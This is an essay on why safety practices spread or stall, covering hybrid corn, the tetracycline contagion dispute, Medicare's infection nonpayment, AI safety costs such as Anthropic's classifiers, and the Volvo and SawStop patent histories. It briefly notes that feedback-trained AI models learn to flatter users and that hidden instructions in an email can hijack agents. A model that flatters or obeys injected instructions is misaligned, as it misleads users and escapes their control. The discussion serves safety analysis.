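An organisation cannot be influenced by a peer's practice that it doesn't know about. Computer security settings are a good example, because people rarely know whether their friends use them. Das, Kramer and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing Security Sensitivity With Social Proof*, showed each of 50,000 Facebook users one of eight announcements promoting three optional security features, including alerts about new logins. Seven announcements mentioned other people's use of the features, and the eighth did not.

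The most effective version simply gave the number of the viewer's friends who used the features. It led 37 percent more people to look into them than the plain announcement did, and more people adopted them as a result. But among those who looked, people who had seen a social announcement were no more likely to adopt the features than people who had seen the plain one.

The number of friends got people's attention but did not otherwise persuade them, whereas Iowa's corn farmers credited their neighbours with persuading them. These findings are compatible because a neighbour can show his crop and answer questions, while a number on a screen only shows that other people have made the choice. An industry body that publishes a count of adopters may get more companies to read about a practice and still have to convince them that it works.

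When people can't see others using a practice, its spread may slow, and social influence may even discourage adoption. Summarising his research in *Social Cybersecurity*, Das reports that social influence helps security tools that other people can observe and take part in, but often hurts those that they can't. One possible reason is that when most use is hidden, people judge a tool by the few users they notice, who may seem unusually anxious or expert.

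### The tetracycline dispute

For decades, the standard evidence that professionals copy one another was a study of how doctors in four small Illinois cities took up tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel published their full account of the study, *Medical Innovation*, in 1966. Their interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues they discussed medicine with and up to three they went to for advice. Prescription records showed when each of 125 general practitioners had first prescribed the drug. Coleman, Katz and Menzel concluded that it had spread from doctor to doctor through these ties, and later researchers used their data to test new theories of networks.

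Van den Bulte and Lilien doubted that doctors had needed each other's advice to adopt tetracycline. Three similar antibiotics were already on the market, two of them chemically close to it. Tetracycline had fewer side effects than its rivals and cost patients the same. A doctor could also try it on one patient and quickly see the result. Doctors were worried about side effects because a scare over one of the rivals in 1952 had cut that drug's market share from 38 to 5 percent in four months.

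Lederle had also promoted the drug heavily under the brand name Achromycin. "We swamped them with Achromycin," one salesman recalled. In the first year the company's budget allowed for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States, or about two a week. Lederle also advertised 26 times in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and its salesmen visited doctors in person.

When the doctors were asked what had influenced them most, 38 percent named salesmen and 20 percent named colleagues. But colleagues were the most common final source of information before a doctor adopted the drug, at 28 percent, compared with 5 percent for salesmen. Van den Bulte and Lilien concluded that colleagues were not very important, although the figures for final sources fit the pattern of the hybrid corn study, in which salesmen informed people and peers persuaded them.

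They then reanalysed the original data, estimating how a doctor's chance of adopting in any month depended on which colleagues had already adopted. Of their four measures of this exposure, two counted colleagues with direct ties to the doctor, and two counted colleagues with similar contacts, with whom he might be competing for standing. All four showed statistically significant contagion, though one only at the lenient 10 percent level. The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the most exposure as for one with none.

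Next they added a measure of marketing, the number of advertising pages in three widely read medical magazines. They assumed that the effect of past advertising faded by a quarter each month. Contagion was no longer significant in any of the four versions, while Lederle's advertising was significant in all of them by the same lenient standard. A model with advertising and no contagion fitted the data about as well as one with both.

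The original researchers may have overlooked marketing because Pfizer, another drug company, had commissioned the project to find out whether to keep advertising in the American Medical Association's journal. The questionnaire therefore asked about that journal and about drug companies' newsletters, but not about ordinary advertisements elsewhere. Coleman later said that he had never seen the four cities.

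The reanalysis has weaknesses too. The advertising figures are national and monthly, so they don't show which doctors saw the advertisements. Anything else that grew over the same months would have fitted the data about as well, and the case for blaming Lederle in particular rests on the history of its campaign. Van den Bulte and Lilien acknowledge that they could not separate hearing about the drug from deciding to use it, so heavy advertising at the first stage could have hidden a moderate influence of colleagues at the second. They showed that the tetracycline data are not evidence of contagion, but they did not rule it out.

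Later studies of doctors took marketing into account from the start and still found contagion. Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011), in *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, found that the strength of contagion depended partly on how much of the product the earlier adopter used. Their finding of contagion is more convincing because Van den Bulte had been the leading sceptic. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, which covers doctors in Manhattan, also reports effects of both marketing and contagion. It estimates the "social multiplier" of marketing, the extra effect from doctors influencing each other, at about 11 percent. Peers probably influence professionals, but much less than a simple graph of adopters would suggest.

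### Testing for a common cause

When organisations adopt a practice one after another, they may be copying each other, but an observer should also ask whether a common cause could have moved them all. That cause might be a new law, an insurer's discount, a well-publicised accident, a demand from a large customer or a sales campaign. The German sociologist Max Weber gave a simple example a century ago: people in a street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because a shower has begun, not because they are copying each other.

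We cannot tell from an S-curve whether adopters imitated one another. Van den Bulte and Lilien point out that if a product's price falls steadily, and the most that people will pay for it follows a bell curve, then sales trace an S even if no buyer knows any other. Fitting the Bass equation to those sales would give a large value for q, the coefficient of imitation, even though no buyer had imitated another.

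A better test compares organisations at the same moment. A law or a national campaign reaches both organisations with many contacts among the adopters and those with few. If those with many are more likely to adopt next, imitation is a reasonable explanation. In the tetracycline data, doctors whose colleagues had adopted were not significantly more likely to follow within any given month. Even when such a difference appears, it may have another cause, because organisations tend to have contacts who resemble them. Two neighbouring hospitals, for example, may adopt a checklist in the same month because they share an insurer.

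If a second company's policy repeats the first one's wording, and especially its mistakes, somebody copied it. The copying shows where the content came from but not why the company adopted the policy, since a company may act because of a new law and then borrow a rival's text to save time.

The American anaesthesia standards show both influences. Lawsuits probably explain why the national society was ready to act, and the society might well have adopted some rule without Harvard's example. Eichhorn's part in both committees helps explain what it adopted. Similarly, AI companies that published safety policies after the first one may have been copying it or responding to the same critics.

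### A simulated technology race

In the models described so far, nobody loses by adopting early. But in a race to market, a company that adopts a safety practice may fall behind one that doesn't. In *Network Diversity Promotes Safety Adoption in Swift Artificial Intelligence Development*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues simulated such a race to see whether the pattern of connections between competitors affects whether they adopt safety practices.

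In their model, teams must complete a fixed number of development steps. At each step a team can take safety precautions, which cost money and slow it down, or skip them. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that finish together share it. A disaster becomes more likely the more often the winners have skipped precautions. If one happens, the teams that took risks lose everything they gained. The simulation uses evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more tend to spread.

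When every team interacted with every other, unsafe conduct often won out even where safe conduct would have been better for the group. Placing the teams on a regular grid, with four neighbours each, made almost no difference. Results improved markedly in networks where a few teams had very many connections and most had few. In these networks, short races still called for regulation, but under fewer conditions, and long races needed little.

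This is a weak basis for optimism about real companies. Only a few companies make the most capable AI systems, and they watch each other closely, so they look more like the group in which everyone interacts with everyone. The model also includes only the risk-takers' losses in a disaster, whereas real accidents harm bystanders. And it assumes that teams learn which strategies succeed, which is hard when the harm is rare. The regular-grid result may be the most useful, because it suggests that dividing an industry into equal small neighbourhoods would not make it safer when precautions make a company lose the race.

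### Choosing the second adopter and making adoption visible

Under the threshold model, the best second target is the organisation that needs the fewest examples before it adopts. This may not be the biggest name in the industry, which is the obvious choice but may be one of the most cautious. A champion can ask each candidate in private how many others would have to go first, and which ones. Some will exaggerate to put off the decision, but the answers may still reveal a gap. If several companies say they would be third and none would be second, the best use of time and money is to make adoption easier for one of them, perhaps by lending it staff or sharing the forms and training material from the first trial. If everyone is waiting for a single example, two companies can agree to start on the same day.

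Centola's results favour a second adopter that shares contacts with the first, so that a third organisation hears from both. Scattering early adopters across an industry spreads the news further but may leave each of them isolated. If the adopters all come from one circle, however, outsiders may decide that the practice only suits organisations of that type. A reasonable compromise is to build a cluster of two or three and then start another elsewhere. If several candidates are equally willing, the study by Iyengar and colleagues is a reason to prefer one that will use the practice heavily, since an organisation that has only signed up has little to tell its peers.

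Many safety practices are invisible to outsiders. A product that a company tested and fixed before release looks the same as an untested one. Adopters can make their choice visible by putting their names on a public list, inviting peers to watch the practice in use, or publishing examples of problems the practice caught. Visits are probably the most persuasive, but the timing matters. Troy High School, for example, drew crowds of visitors before it knew whether it could keep its new timetable going.

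The size of the group also affects how organisations react to an announcement. Some respond to the number of adopters and others to the share. For those that respond to the share, "two of twelve companies" mostly draws attention to the ten that have refused. Early on, it is probably better to name the two adopters and describe what they do, then publish a count once it is impressive. Neither Centola nor Das and colleagues studied organisations, so this advice is extrapolated from studies of individuals making small choices online.

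The Facebook announcements drew attention but did not make the people who looked more likely to adopt, so publicity should come with something to try. Pioneer gave away bags of seed. A champion could similarly offer a peer a month's use of the practice in one department, with someone from the first adopter on hand to help.

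## Financial gain as a reason to adopt

Sociologists had asked which farmers adopted hybrid corn first, but the economist Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, asked why some parts of the United States adopted earlier, faster and more fully than others. For each state and district he fitted a logistic curve, one of the simplest equations that produces an S:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^(−a − bt))

P(t) is the share of corn land planted with hybrids in year t, and K is the ceiling at which that share levels off. The coefficient b sets how fast hybrids spread, and a sets how early the spread starts. Griliches summarised each area's history with K, a and b, and tried to explain all three by profit.

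### Where hybrid corn paid

Hybrid seed had to suit local conditions, so breeders developed it separately for each region. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) dated the seed's arrival in an area by the year in which hybrids covered 10 percent of the corn land. Parts of Iowa reached that point in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Seed companies had gone first to where they could sell the most. The rank correlation between how densely an area grew corn and how early it got hybrids was 0.7, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.9 without the Southeast, where public research stations had produced little of use until the mid-1940s. Southern farmers appeared slow to adopt hybrids partly because they had no seed worth buying.

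Once good seed was on sale, how fast hybrids spread depended on the farmers. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than older varieties almost everywhere, so they added more bushels where the land was already productive. An extra 15 percent is 7.5 bushels on an acre that yields 50, but only 3 on an acre that yields 20. Hybrids spread fastest in and around Iowa and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. Griliches reasoned that a larger gain gives farmers a stronger incentive to switch, and that they notice it sooner despite the normal variation in harvests. The same reasoning helps explain why preventive innovations spread slowly.

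Profit also helped to explain how far adoption went. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but they had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas. Yields there were low and erratic, and the seed was profitable only on irrigated or better land, so the lower adoption figures do not by themselves show that farmers were stubborn.

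Griliches accepted that personality and education might decide which farmer in a district adopted first. He argued that such differences average out across regions, and an index of living standards did not help him explain why some states adopted faster. But he admitted that "poor people" and "poor corn" were so closely linked that the data could rarely separate them. The dry western areas were an exception, because farmers there adopted slowly but were not poor.

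Sociologists replied that farmers respond to what they know and believe about a new seed, which may differ from its real profit. In 1959 Lowell Brandner and Murray Straus reported that hybrid sorghum had spread faster in the parts of Kansas where farmers already knew hybrid corn than in the parts where sorghum paid better. Griliches thought the dispute was partly about words. He predicted that whenever farmers seemed to ignore a profit, closer study would show that the profit was smaller than it had looked. That prediction is hard to test, because an economist can always find another cost to explain why farmers didn't adopt.

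Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, raises a later and more damaging challenge. None of the sources for the 15 to 20 percent advantage dealt with 1932 to 1936, when the first Iowa farmers were adopting. Hybrids did yield more in almost all of the state's field trials, but the larger crop would not have raised profits if the seed cost too much. Sutch sees no clear economic advantage by the spring of 1936. He credits the early adoption to a campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head, Henry Wallace, had founded Pioneer and still had a financial interest in it. The droughts of 1934 and 1936, which one of the hybrids withstood well, then led many other farmers to adopt. If Sutch is right, the campaign and the droughts started the spread, and profit sustained it as the seed improved. Griliches's evidence is strongest for the later stage, since he counts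 hybrids as having arrived only once they are planted on a tenth of the land.

### Mansfield's firms

*Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) tested a similar idea on companies, using twelve innovations in four industries, among them the diesel locomotive and the continuous mining machine. In Mansfield's model, the share of the remaining firms that adopt in a given period depends on how many have already adopted, how profitable the innovation is and how much it costs to install. With some simplifying assumptions, adoption again follows a logistic curve. Firms in this model copy each other, and they copy faster when the innovation is more profitable.

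Metcalfe summarises the results in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*. An important innovation took 5 to 10 years on average to reach half the firms in an industry. Profitability and capital cost explained about nine tenths of the variation in speed between innovations. Adding the durability of old equipment, the growth of firms or the business cycle did not improve the explanation. Adoption within firms was slow too. Of 30 railways that Mansfield studied separately, more than 70 percent took over eight years to switch fully to diesel.

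The nine-tenths figure rests on only twelve cases. All twelve were important innovations that firms did take up, so they can show why some practices spread faster than others but not why a practice stalls. A railway could also compare its fuel and repair bills before and after buying a diesel engine, whereas a company that adopts a safety practice usually cannot make such a comparison.

Metcalfe adds that cost and profitability change as an innovation spreads. Suppliers learn to make it better and more cheaply, so adopting it may later make sense for firms that sensibly refused it at first.

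### When a safety practice pays the firm

A firm that cares only about money will adopt a safety practice if its own gain exceeds its cost, whatever other people gain. In symbols, it adopts if

d × L + B > C

where d is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, L is the part of the loss that the firm itself would bear, B is any other yearly benefit, such as extra sales, and C is the yearly cost. Society would want L to include everyone's losses.

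In an invented example, a chemical plant has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year, and a safety practice would halve it. The accident would cost the firm $40 million and its neighbours $160 million, and the practice costs $500,000 a year. The firm's expected gain is 0.005 × $40 million, or $200,000 a year, so it refuses. The expected gain to the firm and its neighbours together is $1 million a year, twice the cost of the practice.

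| Change | Firm's yearly gain | Yearly cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $500,000 | Refuse |
| A court would make the firm pay half the neighbours' losses | $600,000 | $500,000 | Adopt |
| A customer that insists on the practice brings in $400,000 of profit | $600,000 | $500,000 | Adopt |
| A better design makes the practice cheaper | $200,000 | $150,000 | Adopt |

The discount an insurer can offer for a safety practice depends partly on the firm's liability. If the insurer covers only the firm's own $40 million loss, the practice saves it an average of $200,000 a year, so it can't afford a larger discount than that. If the firm is also liable for half of its neighbours' losses and the policy covers them, the saving rises to $600,000. The insurer can then offer $550,000 off the premium, and the firm adopts. Insurance also makes the firm's gain more certain. A manager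 who would ignore a small chance of a ruinous lawsuit can see a lower bill this year, as American anaesthetists did when insurers began to reward monitoring.

Liability also has a limit, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose the plant's owner is worth $60 million and the law makes it liable for the whole $200 million. It can lose only $60 million, so its expected gain from the practice is $300,000 and it still refuses to adopt it. The larger the possible disaster, the more of the damage the firm has no financial reason to prevent. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could pay for most accidents, but not for a pandemic.

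### Medicare's refusal to pay for infections

Insurers have tried to change this calculation directly through their payment rules. Until October 2008, a hospital could earn more from Medicare, the American government's health insurance for older people, when a patient acquired an infection in its care. Medicare then stopped paying hospitals extra to treat certain complications acquired in their care, including bloodstream infections from central venous catheters and urinary infections from bladder catheters.

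Lee, Kleinman and colleagues looked for a change in infection rates after the rule took effect in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (2012). *Does pay for performance in HAI pay off?* (2012), a post on a blog about hospital infections, summarises their results from 398 hospitals. Both kinds of catheter infection were becoming less common, but the rule made no detectable difference. There was also no change in pneumonia among patients on ventilators, which served as a comparison because the rule did not cover it. Simply comparing the number of infections in 2007 and 2010 would have made the rule look successful.

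The most likely reason is that the penalty was so small. The same post cites a 2009 estimate by Peter McNair that the rule, as applied to six conditions, reduced hospital payments by about $1.1 million a year nationwide. Even if only 3,000 hospitals shared that loss, it would be less than $400 each, too little to justify hiring an infection-control nurse. The penalty was small because Medicare pays a fixed sum for each category of patient, and a hospital lost money only if the infection alone had moved the patient into a better-paid category. Very ill patients usually had some other complication that put them there anyway.

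Other studies found more benefit from the rule. Waters, Daniels and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment for Hospital-Acquired Conditions*, used data from 1,381 hospitals and linked the rule to improving trends in both catheter infections. They found no such improvement in pressure ulcers or injuries from falls, and suggested that hospitals have less reliable ways of preventing those. If so, money can speed up the adoption of a practice that works but cannot make up for the lack of one. Mathias (2017), in *Effect of Medicare's Nonpayment Program on HACs*, reports on a study of 867,584 patients in which complications fell more at hospitals that depended more on Medicare, as one would expect if the money mattered. However, the main results concern the second-lowest quarter of hospitals by dependence on Medicare for one measure and the second-highest for another, so they do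 not show a steady rise with dependence.

Records can also improve without any change on the wards. Kawai, Calderwood and colleagues, in *Impact of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services hospital-acquired conditions policy*, found that hospitals billed for fewer catheter infections immediately after the rule began. They warn that this may reflect a change in how staff coded the bills rather than fewer infections. A sudden drop is suspicious because staff can leave out a billing code sooner than they can be trained to prevent infections.

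None of these studies had a proper control group, because the rule took effect nationally. The rule probably had little or no effect on infections. This fits the findings of Griliches and Mansfield that adoption increases with the size of the financial gain, which was tiny here.

### The safety tax

AI developers call the burden of a safety measure a "safety tax". It includes money spent, for example on the computing power needed to run a filter, as well as delay and any loss of product quality. The word "tax" is slightly misleading, because safety measures are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

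Some safety measures have turned out to pay for themselves. The best example is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method in 2017, partly as safety research, to get AI systems to pursue goals that are hard to write down. In its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size. Applying the method to the full-size model took less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and rival chatbots soon did too.

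A developer that skipped the method would have had a worse product, and could have seen this within days by asking the same questions of a model with the method and one without it. Adoption therefore needed no law or appeal to conscience. In Rogers's terms, the practice had an obvious relative advantage and was easy to try.

But commercial success depends on what customers like, which may not be the part that prevents harm. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so training a model on their feedback can also teach it to flatter. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists models that reinforce users' harmful beliefs among the problems that still need research.

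### A filter that became cheaper

A filter against dangerous requests is a harder test, because it doesn't benefit the ordinary customer. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts written to bypass a model's rules, particularly requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

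The first prototype was hard to break, but it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. In January 2025 Anthropic reported an improved version that added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of real traffic. A year later it reported another version that added about 1 percent to the computing and refused 0.05 percent of traffic. Most of the saving came from checking in two stages. A test that needs very little computing is applied to all traffic, using signals already present inside the main model, and a classifier that needs more computing is used only for suspicious cases.

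For a hypothetical company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the cost of the extra computing would have fallen from $237 million to $10 million. Many companies that would refuse to pay the first sum might pay the second to avoid a scandal or a new law. The underlying percentages come from Anthropic, which has an interest in good results, and they may differ for other companies' models and traffic. Still, a fall of this size in one year means an early estimate of a safety tax is a poor guide to its eventual size.

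### What insurers and customers ask for

If AI companies expected to pay for the harm they cause, insurers might push them towards safer practices. In 2026 insurers are doing so only to a limited extent. In January, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A business without cover bears its own losses, so it has a stronger reason to prevent them, but it gets no guidance on how. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, works more like the insurers who rewarded anaesthetists. It insures AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) and ties the cover to an audit against AIUC-1, its own standard on areas such as security, reliability and harmful output.

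Unlike Harvard's insurer, insurers of AI agents have no long record of claims to base their prices on, because the agents have been in wide use for only a couple of years and change every few months. A catastrophe would also hit many policyholders at once, which makes it hard to insure at any price. Insurance will probably do more about the frequent, modest failures of AI products than about the rare disasters that worry safety researchers most.

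Customers have a more immediate interest in safety. Bengio and colleagues report that doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents are now holding back their adoption. A bank will not give an agent access to its accounts if a hidden instruction in an email can hijack the agent. The seller therefore profits from practices that protect the customer's own money and data, because customers will pay for them. Examples include giving an agent only the access it needs, recording what it does and making sure a person can stop it. Customers have much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger make a pathogen.

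A large customer can also give a company a financial reason not to adopt a safety practice. In 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the Department of Defense over the company's limits on military use. The designation prevents federal contractors from using Anthropic's products. The limits therefore cost the company sales, which makes B negative in the formula used for the chemical plant.

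### Whether optional safeguards slow only the careful

Some advocates of regulation argue that research on new safeguards can make matters worse if nobody has to use them. Only careful companies will adopt the safeguards, and they will fall behind, because testing takes time and computing power and a model that fails a test may need retraining. The gap then widens, because investors prefer the leaders and the leaders have better models to help build the next generation. Eventually the most capable AI belongs to a company that skipped the safeguards. The simulated technology race gave a similar result when every team competed with every other. On this view, the money spent on safeguard research would do more good if campaigners used it to get a law passed, because a law would slow every company.

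The weakest step in the argument is the claim that safeguards slow a company down enough to matter. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025 by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, argues that safeguards need not do this. He says a leading developer can do the expensive early work on a safeguard, find out what breaks, and make it cheap enough that rivals adopt it too. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on price, and gives training on human feedback as an example from AI.

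Karnofsky also says that many AI developers do not believe in the risks, rejecting the idea that everyone in the field would like to slow down but fears being overtaken. So if the cautious people left, he says, progress would slow only slightly and the others would be delighted. That makes cheap safeguards more valuable, because an unconvinced developer may still accept one that costs almost nothing.

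His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in the company and an obvious interest in the answer. Still, when his interviewer suggested that fiercer competition might leave Anthropic with no resources to spare for safety, he called it "a very strong possibility". He also thinks that the risk cannot become really low without government policy. The disagreement is therefore about whether developing safeguards before such policy exists helps, or only handicaps the companies that use them.

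The evidence is mixed. The leading companies' models have remained similar in ability despite their differences over safety, so the tax has not yet made the careful companies uncompetitive. OpenAI described its own two-stage filter for dangerous biological questions in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's report, though both companies may have been responding to the same advances in their models. However, Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. They describe the science of preventing AI-generated sexual abuse images as comparatively mature, and name adoption and common standards among the main obstacles. If affordable methods spread by themselves, adoption should be less of an obstacle.

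Following a dozen or so safeguards from their first versions onwards would provide better evidence. For each one, researchers would need to know its cost over time, when each developer began using it, and whether a law or a customer had required it by then. They should leave out safeguards that improve the product, since both sides expect those to spread. If developers with little interest in safety adopted the rest soon after the cost fell, and before anyone required them, Karnofsky's case would be much stronger. If they waited for a law however cheap the safeguards became, the advocates of regulation would be right about adoption. To show that safeguards also put careful companies at a disadvantage, the advocates would need release dates and test results in which those companies fall further behind with each safeguard they add.

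## Property rights over a practice and over its gains

Property rights affect the spread of a practice in two ways. Someone may own the practice itself, through a patent or trade secret, and can then charge for it or refuse to share it. An organisation that adopts a practice may also lack a secure claim to the benefits. For instance, a hospital might be free to copy a checklist but see no point in doing so if its insurer will keep all the savings.

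Ownership gives inventors a reason to invent. But a safety practice does the most good when everyone uses it, and its owner may earn more by restricting its use.

### The Chamberlens' secret forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of doctors in England, invented the obstetric forceps, which grip a baby's head during a difficult birth. White, in *The Obstetrical Forceps*, dates the invention to the first half of the seventeenth century. Donaldson (1912), in *Some Observations on the Use of Obstetrical Forceps*, estimates that the family used the forceps privately for three or four generations. Other doctors generally learned of forceps only in the first half of the eighteenth century, after two practitioners, Chapman and Giffard, introduced an instrument of their own.

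The family tried to sell the secret. Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, recounts that Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 and tried to prove its worth on a patient of François Mauriceau, a leading obstetrician. The woman was very small and had rickets, and Chamberlen failed to deliver the child and fatally ruptured her womb. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, describes how the instruments were later found hidden behind a trapdoor in the family's old house in Essex, along with a petition in which the family hinted that it would reveal its method if the House of Commons paid for it.

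A secret is hard to sell because buyers want to know what they are getting, and once they know, they don't need to pay. A patent avoids this problem by making the invention public while reserving the right to use it.

Nobody can say how many deaths the secrecy caused, because forceps were dangerous when used unskilfully, as the Paris case showed, and the early ones were crude. But secrecy also delayed their improvement. Later doctors lengthened the shaft and added a curve to fit the pelvis, and they could hardly have done so without seeing the instrument.

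### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo took the opposite course with the three-point seat belt, which crosses the hips and the chest. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the belt, and the first car with it as standard reached a dealer in August 1959. According to Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50*, the company took out an "open patent" that let anyone use the design for free. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to share it later, to around 1963.

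Volvo may have given away less than the story suggests. Another three-point belt already existed, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that the office was unsure whether Bohlin's was new enough to patent. A rival that wanted to copy Bohlin's belt might have been able to challenge the patent.

Volvo admits that the free design did not catch on at once. The company credits the breakthrough to a report it presented in 1967 on 28,000 accidents in Sweden, which found that the belt reduced injuries by about 50 to 60 percent. Drivers who wore belts may have been more careful, so the belt may not account for the whole reduction. By 1967 the United States had also passed its law requiring belts in new cars, which would have led manufacturers to fit them whatever Volvo published. Getting people to wear the belts took longer still, and many countries needed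 a law to do it.

Volvo lost little by sharing the belt because it sold whole cars, and few people would have chosen a car for its belt alone. It also gained a reputation for safety that it still uses. Sixty years later, Volvo Cars opened a digital library of its safety research and presented it as a continuation of sharing the belt.

### SawStop's table-saw brake

The safety device was the main reason to buy a saw from SawStop, an American company. Its founder, Stephen Gass, a patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, began work on a brake for table saws in 1999. The saw sends a small electrical signal through the blade. Contact with skin changes the signal, and the brake then jams a piece of aluminium into the blade, stopping it within five milliseconds. The user gets a small cut instead of losing a finger. In *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory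 Standard*, Adler (2017) put table saw amputations in the United States at about 11 a day. Adler was a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates such products.

Gass and his partners began offering licences to the big manufacturers in 2000, without success. According to Midpage's *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Inc* (2015), SawStop later alleged that the manufacturers had agreed at a meeting in October 2001 that either all of them would adopt the brake or none would. They had a plausible motive, because if one company had adopted it, anyone injured by another company's saw could have argued in court that a safer design was available. An appeal court allowed the boycott claim to go ahead in 2015, but SawStop lost a further appeal in 2018, so the pact remains an allegation.

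After SawStop began selling its own saws in November 2004, the two sides gradually reversed positions, with competitors seeking licences and SawStop reluctant to grant them. Stuart (2024), in *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech*, quotes letters that Grizzly, another saw maker, gave to the CPSC. In 2011 Gass told Grizzly that royalties from Grizzly would be worth less than what SawStop could earn by selling the same number of saws itself. When Grizzly asked again in 2023, SawStop's chief executive replied, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future." Grizzly chose which letters to release, but these are hard to interpret as anything other than reluctance to license.

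Some invented figures illustrate Gass's reasoning. Suppose SawStop makes $200 on each saw it sells and would get a $40 royalty on each licensed saw. One lost sale would cancel out five royalties, so licensing is profitable only if fewer than one in five licensed saws replace a SawStop sale. If a law required a brake on every saw, SawStop would lose its selling point anyway and could collect royalties from the whole market. SawStop therefore had good reason to refuse licences while campaigning for a law, as it did.

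SawStop's patents kept a competing safety device off the US market. Bosch, a German manufacturer, developed the REAXX, a saw with its own injury-prevention system. SawStop filed a complaint in 2015, and a judge at the US International Trade Commission found that the saw infringed two of SawStop's patents but not two others. In January 2017 the commission barred Bosch from importing the saw or selling it in the country. ToolGuyd's *Table Saws Might Still Require SawStop-Like Safety Tech* reports that the two patents have since expired.

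Gass and his colleagues had asked the CPSC for a mandatory standard in April 2003. The CPSC proposed one in May 2017 and a revised version in November 2023. Under both proposals, a saw could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached the blade at one metre per second. In *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (Federal Register, 2023), the CPSC estimated that the revised rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year and put the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion. The industry preferred its own voluntary standard, which had called for better blade guards since 2010, but the CPSC found no sign that injuries had fallen.

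Opponents objected that the rule would hand one company control of the market. SawStop had promised to license the brake to everyone for no more than 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price once a rule existed. Adler cited an estimate that this would add $37 to $57 to the cost of a typical bench saw, the cheapest and most common kind. Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024) reports that SawStop went further in February 2024, pledging to give the public one of its patents on the day a rule took effect.

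Three months later SawStop sued Felder, an Austrian manufacturer whose saw pulls the blade below the table before a hand reaches it. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) pointed out that SawStop held more than 100 patents and that the lawsuit relied on three outside the pledge. The two companies settled that July, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*.

On 29 September 2025 the CPSC withdrew the proposed rule. It does not intend to issue a final version, and any future attempt would have to start with a new proposal (Federal Register, 2025). The patents gave opponents a good argument. Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, objected in September to requiring one company's technology. But the CPSC had announced in August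 that it planned to drop several rules that no longer matched its priorities, so the rule might have failed even without the patent dispute.

Patents were only part of the reason the brake spread slowly. Manufacturers turned down the chance to use it, and without the prospect of a patent Gass might never have spent years developing it. The greater harm came after 2004, when the company that controlled the brake also competed with everyone who needed it.

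### What happens when a court cancels a patent

How often patents hold back later inventions is hard to measure, because the most promising technologies attract both more patents and more follow-up work. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) addresses this problem by using the random assignment of judges at the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. A computer assigns three judges to each patent case, and individual judges' rates of voting to invalidate patents ranged from 24 to 76 percent. If three judges each vote against a patent 30 percent of the time, independently of one another, a majority will invalidate it in about 22 percent of cases. If each does so 60 percent of the time, the figure is 65 percent. Whether a patent survives therefore depends partly on chance.

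Galasso and Schankerman used this luck to study 1,357 rulings from 1983 to 2008. They measured later invention by counting how often other companies' new patents cited the disputed one. The law requires new patents to cite relevant earlier ones, even those a court has cancelled. Cancelling a patent raised citations over the next five years by about 50 percent on average. The increase began only in the third year, which suggests that new inventors needed time to build on the technology. Publicity from the case would probably have raised citations sooner.

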